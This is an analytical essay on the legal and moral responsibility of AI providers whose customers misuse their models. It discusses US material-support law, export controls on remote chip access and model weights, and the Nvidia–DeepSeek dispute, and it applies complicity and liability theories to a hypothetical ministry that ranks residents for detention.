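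American criminal law bans "material support" to listed terrorist groups, including training, which it defines as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". The ban also covers expert advice or assistance based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), several Americans wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. They argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court upheld it six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. Americans could still speak independently in the group's favour, but they could not coordinate with it to provide the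 training.

On the majority's reading, helpers who know that the group is on the list or engages in terrorism violate the ban even if they don't want any violence. This makes the ban stricter than most accomplice law. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have required the government to prove that people who taught or advocated peaceful methods knew or intended that this would assist terrorism.

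The exception for general knowledge is more likely to cover a lecture on computing than a computing service, because the statute also bans services. A provider that knowingly sold ordinary API access to a listed group could therefore commit the crime without customizing anything. The ban would apply to the ministry only if the State Department had listed it. The department rarely lists government bodies, but it listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards in 2019.

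### Remote use of chips and models

Export controls fit AI badly in one respect, because a foreign customer can use a chip or model that never leaves the United States. BIS advised in 2009 that offering computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took a similar view of hosted software, which foreign customers could use remotely if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company could rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy, and API access generally needed no licence.

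The last condition could matter for a language model. If a model gave a foreign customer unpublished instructions for making a controlled part, the answer might be an export of technology, even though no employee of the provider wrote or read it. Answers drawn from published material would not raise this problem.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts sales of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips. Shops and social networks can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

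The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will exceed a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate a chip's share, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. For Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market, the result is about:

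1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 of these chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between two buildings. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

The rule regulates chips and the data centres that hold them, not the sale of answers from a model. It is hard to argue that an ordinary API customer is also receiving computing power, though someone could argue this about a Chinese company that uses an API very heavily. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about older arrangements legally contestable.

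Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would let BIS control remote access to American goods, software or technology whose use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Because the bill covers software, BIS might be able to use it to regulate API access to some models. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, finds the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill in late June, when it still needed supporters.

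*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that a milder bill, the proposed Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Companies would find such misuse difficult to detect if they can't read what their customers are doing.

### Training models and handing over weights

The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 13 May 2025, warned that US persons may need a licence to help train an AI model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies when they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement explains how BIS interprets its existing rules. It does not ban all AI work for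 Chinese companies, or even all work for the Chinese military, since some military uses, such as scheduling hospital appointments, are not obviously military intelligence.

Fine-tuning could count as training, because BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model and using optimization algorithms to improve its performance, which is also how fine-tuning works. BIS sets no minimum amount of computing, unlike the European Commission with its one-third rule. A specialist who knowingly helps a Chinese military intelligence unit fine-tune a model on 40,000 files would struggle to argue that the job was too small to matter, especially since section 744.6 covers any service that may assist such a unit.

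The statement also makes it riskier to ignore warning signs. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that the statement puts cloud companies on notice about Chinese customers, which may let BIS infer that they knew about a violation. BIS says companies may not "self-blind". It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company broke no US rule. Foreign parties on this list face special licence requirements.

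Rules on model weights have become looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights. An American provider that sends a finished model abroad now probably needs no licence ordinarily, although the rules on embargoes, listed customers and prohibited uses still apply. Published weights are generally exempt, like other published information.

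### Nvidia and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised Washington in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones but had needed far less computing power. A year later, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House committee on China, said Nvidia had helped DeepSeek.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote that documents Nvidia had given the committee show that its technology development staff helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The documents also record that DeepSeek's V3 model needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for its full training, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek has said it used.

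The two phrases that Moolenaar quotes are weaker evidence than they seem. Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, which describes the co-design as DeepSeek's own achievement, so Nvidia's staff may have been quoting the report. They may still have helped, and the committee has seen documents that the public has not. But the figure of 2.788 million hours doesn't show how much Nvidia contributed to the training's efficiency.

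Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian research lab at the time. It "was not on any U.S. blacklist", and no public record identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia treated it as a legitimate partner "deserving of standard technical support". The letter cites later reports that military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners had deployed DeepSeek's models, and that Chinese police were building them into surveillance systems.

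The "standard" support is in some tension with the "extensive" help that Moolenaar criticises elsewhere in the letter. If Nvidia gave DeepSeek the same help as other large customers, a rule against it would affect many ordinary sales, but a rule that leaves routine support alone would be easier to write if the engineers did something special. The letter doesn't describe their work in enough detail to tell which is true.

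Nvidia replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It added that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Nvidia disputed the military danger but didn't deny that it had helped. It also didn't address Moolenaar's concern that a military may adopt a model because it is good and free, whatever chips its developer used.

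### What was illegal and what critics want to ban

In the letter, Moolenaar does not identify a rule that Nvidia broke by helping DeepSeek. The documents describe help given in 2024. Nvidia had sold H800s in China before the United States restricted them in 2023, and DeepSeek could keep using the chips it already had. Nvidia would have needed a licence to share controlled information about designing or making advanced chips, but Moolenaar doesn't allege that it shared any. Section 744.6 required a licence to knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, but Moolenaar's account of what was public in 2024 makes it hard to prove that Nvidia knowingly did so.

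Even if Nvidia had foreseen more, its help might still have been legal. Hospital use and ordinary policing are not military intelligence. A prosecutor would have to connect the help to a prohibited user or purpose, and show that someone at Nvidia knew of the connection or was aware that it was highly probable.

Moolenaar's proposals mostly concern chips and Chinese AI models rather than technical help. He asked the Commerce Department to strictly enforce the conditions on sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the Trump administration had just allowed into China, even if this ended the sales. He also wanted rules to address the risks of using Chinese AI models in the United States. He did not ask for a licence requirement for engineers who help Chinese companies train models, though his account of DeepSeek supports having one.

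The table separates the law from the proposals.

| Conduct | Law in 2024 | Law in December 2026 | What critics want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese AI company | Licence needed, but chips bought earlier stayed in use | Licence needed; H200 sales possible on conditions | Much stricter enforcement, even if sales stop |
| Helping the company train a civilian model | Generally lawful without controlled technology or a prohibited user or use | Same | Moolenaar criticises it but proposes no specific ban |
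| Renting chips to the company from a data centre abroad | Generally lawful | Chip exporter needs a licence if it knows the data centre will exceed the threshold | Direct power to control remote access |
| Selling the company API access to a model | Generally lawful | Probably the same | The House bill could allow controls |

The threshold in the November rule might not prevent the training of another model like V3. Without a licence, a data centre could rent at most about 760 H800s to Chinese companies. Those chips could train such a model in five months, using 2.788 million GPU hours, if training ran as efficiently on fewer chips. Better know-how would shorten that time, so a limit on chips becomes less effective as engineers learn to use them well.

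In July lawmakers moved to add three further export-control measures against China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had recently stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. The rule mainly covers chips and data centres, so an engineer who only gives a Chinese lab advice is in much the same legal position as in 2024.

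A ban on technical help would have drawbacks. Suppliers' engineers often fix faults, improve security and learn how customers use a product, which may be how they first notice that a civilian lab is working for the army. But it is also hard to defend a chip restriction that lets the seller's best engineers help customers get around its effects. A narrower rule could require a licence only for unpublished, hands-on help with very large training runs. It would still have to define "hands-on", and companies would dispute which support calls count.

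### Would the ministry's provider need a licence?

The answer for the ministry depends much more on who it is than on how much help it gets. Suppose first that it is in a country without special restrictions and is not on any US list.

In version A the model stays on the provider's computers, so BIS would probably not regard the ministry's use of it as an export. In version B the provider sends the ministry a finished model, which is an export, but it probably needs no licence now that the entry for model weights is gone. In version C the engineers may send software abroad and explain how it works, which probably needs no licence either unless they use controlled technology.

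The engineers' knowledge of the detentions does not change this, because detaining government critics is not one of the purposes listed in section 744.6, and the ranking is not a weapon or a reactor. The provider in version C could therefore comply with export law and still face a serious claim as an accomplice. The government can close this gap by putting the ministry on a list.

| The ministry's status | A: API access | B: Supported fine-tuning | C: Embedded engineers |
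|---|---|---|---|
| On no US list | No licence | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| On the Commerce Department's Entity List | Probably no licence | Licence to send the model | Licence to send software; pure advice is less clear |
| A military intelligence service in China or Russia | Licence if the provider knows | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse | Licence, which BIS would probably refuse |
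| Under full Treasury sanctions | Illegal without Treasury permission | Illegal without Treasury permission | Illegal without Treasury permission |

The Entity List mainly restricts items. In 2019 the Commerce Department listed police bodies and AI companies that it linked to repression in Xinjiang. A similar listing could stop the provider from sending the ministry a model, but probably not from answering the ministry's requests through an API. The effect on embedded engineers is less certain, because code they write from scratch in the ministry's office may not be an American export.

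Treasury sanctions are better suited to services than export controls are. When the department fully sanctions an organisation, Americans generally can't deal with it, whether by selling API access or sending a team. The Treasury imposed such sanctions on Cuba's interior ministry in 2021 for serious human rights abuse. An automated sale can violate these sanctions, and a company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. Version A, in which the ministry opens an account in its own name, would be an easy violation to detect.

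If the provider were European, the authorities could consider whether the ranking system was a surveillance product under Article 5, which covers products specially designed for covert surveillance by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The phone contacts in the files make it plausible that the system qualifies, but the informants' reports and travel records make it look more like ordinary police software. If it did qualify, the fine-tuned model in version B could need a licence, because the provider designed it for this purpose and sends it abroad.

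The timing of a listing also matters. If the United States put the ministry on the Entity List in the fifth month, after newspapers had reported the detentions, the engineers in version C would need a licence to send the next software update. The specialists in version B would have handed over their model more than two months earlier, and the ministry could keep using it without any further export.

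## Should responsibility grow with customization?

The law is inconsistent on whether a provider that gives a customer more help should bear more responsibility for what the customer does. Working closely with a customer counts against a provider in accomplice law and negligence. Under the AI Act, it can matter less than whose name is on the system, and under export law, it can matter less than which government list the customer is on.

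### The case for a rising scale

People who work closely with a customer usually learn what the work is for, and they can object, change the design or leave. Their contribution is also more specific to the customer's purpose. The scoring method in version C exists only because the ministry wanted residents ranked, while the model in version A would exist even if the ministry had never opened an account. The provider in version C is also paid specifically for making this ranking work.

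Many engineers seem to think about responsibility this way. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. Participants believed they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. A technical lead who sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry expected to vet customers, while a researcher with a general method for improving models saw no particular way to abuse it.

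The public may care less about how close someone was to a harm than about whether they intended it. In four experiments reported in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked people about crimes in which one person tells another to harm a victim. Participants blamed both people less when their acts were further removed from the harm, but intent affected the judgments more. This is weak evidence about AI providers because a hired attacker is very different from a software company.

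Custom work often gives a provider knowledge of what its customer is doing and the power to object. But a provider can have both without customizing anything, and an engineer can do extensive custom work without either. Only the specific contribution and the fee are inherent to customization, so the claim that responsibility always grows with customization has to be based mostly on those two factors.

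### Taking part in a wrong

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a group's wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. If Kutz is right, a provider in version C can't excuse itself by saying that the ministry would have hired a competitor.

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) recounts two of Kutz's examples. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit despite any private doubts about the company's aims. In the second, Miriam, a pacifist, researches technology that will probably go into weapons, at a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger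 project. An engineer in version C who claims to be just connecting databases is in a similar position.

Pauer-Studer objects that this reply relies too much on psychology, because some people are comfortable separating their job from its results. She would ask whether their description of the job is coherent, given the practices they take part in. Suppose an engineer in version C describes the job as improving accuracy. Accuracy here means agreeing with the ministry about whom to question, so the description fails even if the engineer believes it.

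Both of Kutz's examples involve employees, but *Problematic Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) also applies the theory to people linked by a contract. The theory fits API access less well. *Complicity* (Kutz, 2000) has a separate discussion of what Kutz calls facilitation, which is aiding a wrong without intending to promote it. The theory therefore gives us a reason to treat version C differently from version A, but not a smooth scale between them, because an engineer who knowingly joins the project for a week has taken part, as has one who stays for a year.

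### Contributing to a wrong

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin start from causes instead. They define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it.

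Their theory allows for degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary that applies it to technology, gives this formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew about both the contribution and the wrong. Badness refers to the main wrong, in this case the detentions. Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1, with badness at 0.8 and no shared purpose, because the provider only wants its fee. The other numbers are invented too:

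| | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, if the provider had no way of knowing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Version A, after an employee reads the instruction and leaves the account open | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Version C, after the fourth month | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Customization increases the helper's contribution to the wrong. The formula multiplies that contribution by a factor for whether the helper could have known about the wrong. If the helper could not have known, that factor is zero, so even a large contribution adds no blame.

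Customization also doesn't increase every part of the contribution. According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, the theory measures how essential, central, close to the harm and irreversible a contribution is. The model in version A is very close to the harm because it scores each file shortly before officers act. The specialists in version B finish their work earlier, so their contribution is less close to the harm, but they can't take the model back.

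The technology summary classifies consultants as co-principals if they customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. It classifies a researcher who merely improves a face-recognition algorithm as a contributor. The co-principal label does not clearly fit the engineers in version C, because co-principals adopt the plan as their own and these engineers may regret the detentions. They look more like collaborators, the summary's term for people who go along with someone else's plan. The engineer who wrote the rule about demonstrations is harder to classify, because singling out demonstrators is arguably part of the wrong itself.

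### Harms that are easier to prevent in the model

If responsibility grows with customization, a model's developer could bear too little of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that if a facial-recognition service works badly for some groups, every application that relies on it inherits the problem. An embedded engineer may be unable to fix the model, particularly if another company made it.

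Misuse of a generic service can also harm far more people. If one in a thousand of a provider's million customers is abusive, and each of those harms 50 people, they harm 50,000 people in total, compared with the several hundred the ministry detains.

But one company can take on more responsibility without reducing another's. The developer can owe everyone a properly tested model with sensible safeguards, and should spend more on these as it gains customers. The engineers answer separately for what they build. Some safeguards require no knowledge of any particular customer. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face, into face recognition, which identifies the person. Customers could still train a face recognition system themselves, but with more effort.

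### Driving away the engineers who could help

Embedded engineers sometimes make a system safer. In version C they could catch the misdialled calls before officers see the list. If sending engineers makes the provider liable, it may sell the ministry an API account instead, and the ministry's own programmers may never check for such mistakes.

This objection is persuasive only if the ministry would build the ranking anyway and build it worse. If the ministry couldn't build it without the provider's help, driving the engineers away is a good result. The Microsoft case also gives reason to doubt that engineers who work closely with a customer will raise the alarm.

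Rewarding careful work is a better way to keep useful engineers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* discusses a compromise in which AI developers that follow industry best practices would be largely safe from lawsuits. A similar rule could protect embedded engineers who test for mistakes. It should not protect the project as a whole, because a system that finds demonstrators could pass every accuracy test.

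The same essay proposes replacing most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate. A reader objected that the central question is what a negligent developer owes an injured outsider who has no contract with it. The essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but it is hard to see why the ministry would agree to compensate its critics.

### The incentive not to look

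If a provider is responsible only for what it knows, it can save money by knowing less. Suppose a few abusive customers bring in $5 million a year, and a team that could find them costs $1 million. Once the team finds them, the provider has to give up the $5 million or risk being held responsible. If it never hires the team, it keeps the $5 million, saves the $1 million, and can truthfully say it didn't know about the abuse.

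The legal rule on wilful blindness may not cover a company that never set up a way to find out what its customers were doing. Under the stricter standard in Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), helpers are responsible if they "could and should have known", meaning that the fact was discoverable and worth the time and effort of finding out. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to fertility clinics and distinguishes doctors who fail to learn what their job requires them to know from doctors whose suppliers hide the evidence.

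A duty to inquire would bring this standard into the rules for AI providers. Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing "know your customer" checks from finance. In version A, the provider could notice that an interior ministry has opened an account, ask what it is for and search for published reports of abuse. In version B, the specialists should also ask what happens to people with high scores, and in version C, the engineers should keep asking after launch. So the duty would grow with customization, partly because each extra question takes less effort when staff already work with the customer.

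The ministry may lie, and such checks usually reveal only one or two steps of the supply chain. But a provider that asked and received a false answer is in a much better moral position than one that never asked. A provider can also check who a customer is without reading its files, so the duty leaves customers a good deal of privacy.

Providers also need some legal protection when they monitor customers, because otherwise any report they write could be used as evidence against them. The law could stop plaintiffs from using a monitoring programme as proof of wrongdoing, and give the provider a short time to investigate and act. The protection should end if the provider confirms the abuse but keeps serving the customer, even if it has filed a report.

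### When every company points to another

Even a provider that looks carefully may see only part of the problem. Suppose one company trains the ministry's model, a second hosts it, a third supplies the travel records and a fourth sends the engineers. Each company can see only so far along this supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call its "accountability horizon". The developer doesn't know how the ministry uses the model, and the engineers who do may not know how it was trained. Often no company knows enough about both to assess the risk properly.

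Outsiders may struggle even to identify the companies involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that evidence on how organisations in these chains are connected is relatively underdeveloped. Commercial confidentiality probably keeps companies from sharing what they know about risks, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

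The people Widder and Nafus interviewed generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but thought preventing it was someone else's job. One compared the work to selling pipe-making equipment to a buyer who then used it to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus took such remarks as sincere descriptions of how the work is organised, not excuses.

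Working closer to the customer did not always make developers more aware of how their work was used. The virtual-reality lead was glad that programme managers dealt with users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Another participant's team built a system on a customer's site but could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype. A rule that responsibility always rises with customization might therefore encourage companies to divide up custom work so that no one appears close to the harm.

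Cobbe and colleagues want each company to be accountable for what it does and controls, but they offer no concrete scheme. They point out that AI providers often reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming legal responsibility for how it is used. It seems fair that a company that keeps that much control should also keep some responsibility.

Another response is strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Some scholars argue for applying it to algorithmic systems because blame is hard to assign among many people, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. A detainee would not have to prove which engineer was careless, but someone would still have to decide which company pays.

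### The investors' case for shielding developers

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome this presumption when responsibility clearly lies with the developer, for instance because the developer designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm has an obvious interest in this rule, since its returns depend on a growing AI market and the rule would protect the kind of companies it backs.

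Some of its arguments are good. A developer afraid of lawsuits might refuse whole categories of harmless requests, or stop publishing models that others can adapt. Large companies can survive years of litigation more easily than startups, so heavy liability could leave the market to a few of them.

The proposal works best for version A before anyone at the provider could reasonably have known about the ranking. It works badly when the user is a government that courts can't reach. a16z also wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the damages. If a court awarded a detainee $100,000 and found the ministry 90% at fault, the provider would owe $10,000 and the ministry might never pay the rest. The detainee would then have very little of the meaningful recourse the firm says people harmed by AI should have.

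### Three rules compared

A rule based on customization is easy to apply, because a court can find most of what it needs in a contract and a list of staff. A rule based on knowledge and control requires the court to determine what the provider knew or should have known about the abuse, and whether it could have stopped it. The third rule puts liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

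Suppose the wrong phone matches in version C cause $10 million of harm. The ministry could check all 40,000 files by hand at $10 each, for $400,000. An engineer could write an automatic check for $50,000. The developer could prevent the harm only by refusing all police work, losing $100 million in mostly harmless business. The engineer's employer should therefore be liable for the mistakes, even if nobody there meant any harm.

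This reasoning is less useful for the detention of demonstrators. The ministry could prevent the detentions at the lowest cost, by dropping the policy, but it wants them and may be immune from suit. A sensible version of the rule would consider only the parties that liability can influence and look for the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may well be the provider.

The three rules can give quite different answers about how much responsibility the provider bears:

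| | Customization | Knowledge and control | Cheapest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access, no warning | Little | Little, unless basic checks would have revealed the ranking | Some, for cheap checks it skipped |
| API access after a specific warning | Little | Much, while it can close the account | Much, since closing one account is cheap |
| Embedded engineers who know of the detentions | Much | Much | Much, if they can cheaply fix or stop the system |
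| Custom work by an engineer who was not told the purpose | Much | Depends on what the company knew or should have asked | Depends on how easily it could have found out |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is probably right, but these tests need an order of priority for when they conflict. For complicity in deliberate abuse, knowledge and control should come first, together with a duty to inquire that grows with customization. For mistakes, it is often better to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because this encourages whoever can fix the problem to do so.

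### A provider that has been warned

Suppose a human rights group writes to the provider in version A. It names the ministry's account, attaches a leaked copy of the instruction about demonstrators and identifies three people officers detained using the list. The provider still hasn't customized anything, so on a strict rising scale its responsibility would be almost unchanged.

That is hard to defend when the provider can check the claim and stop scoring the files within minutes. American accomplice law might still excuse the provider, much as copyright law excused Cox. But morally the provider is now close to an engineer who learns of the detentions and keeps the system running, though its contribution is less specific than the engineer's.

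Warnings can be false, and a government could use false ones to get its critics' accounts closed. The provider should therefore act on details it can check, such as the account name and the wording of the instruction. If its contract prevents it from reading the prompts, it can ask the ministry for an explanation and suspend the scoring until it gets one. A wrongful suspension might set the ministry's work back a few days, which is less serious than the weeks a resident could spend in jail if the provider wrongly delayed.

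### An engineer who was not told the purpose

One engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed faced a real case of this kind. A client asked her team for "object tracking", but the training videos showed garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised the system would record workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away.

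She may have been the only person on the team who looked at the videos. If she hadn't, the team might have built the system without learning what it was for. A rule based on customization would hold them equally responsible whether or not they knew, which seems unfair to people who had no reason to suspect anything. But their employer had accepted paid work that involved filming people, and could have asked the client why it wanted them tracked.

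The ministry could hide its purpose better than the garment client did. It might replace names with codes, label the verdicts 1 and 0 and call the project "case prioritisation". An engineer who asked what the labels meant and got a plausible lie would bear little or no blame for the detentions. If the provider's sales manager knew the truth and kept it from the engineer, the company would still be responsible, and the engineer's ignorance would be further evidence against the manager.
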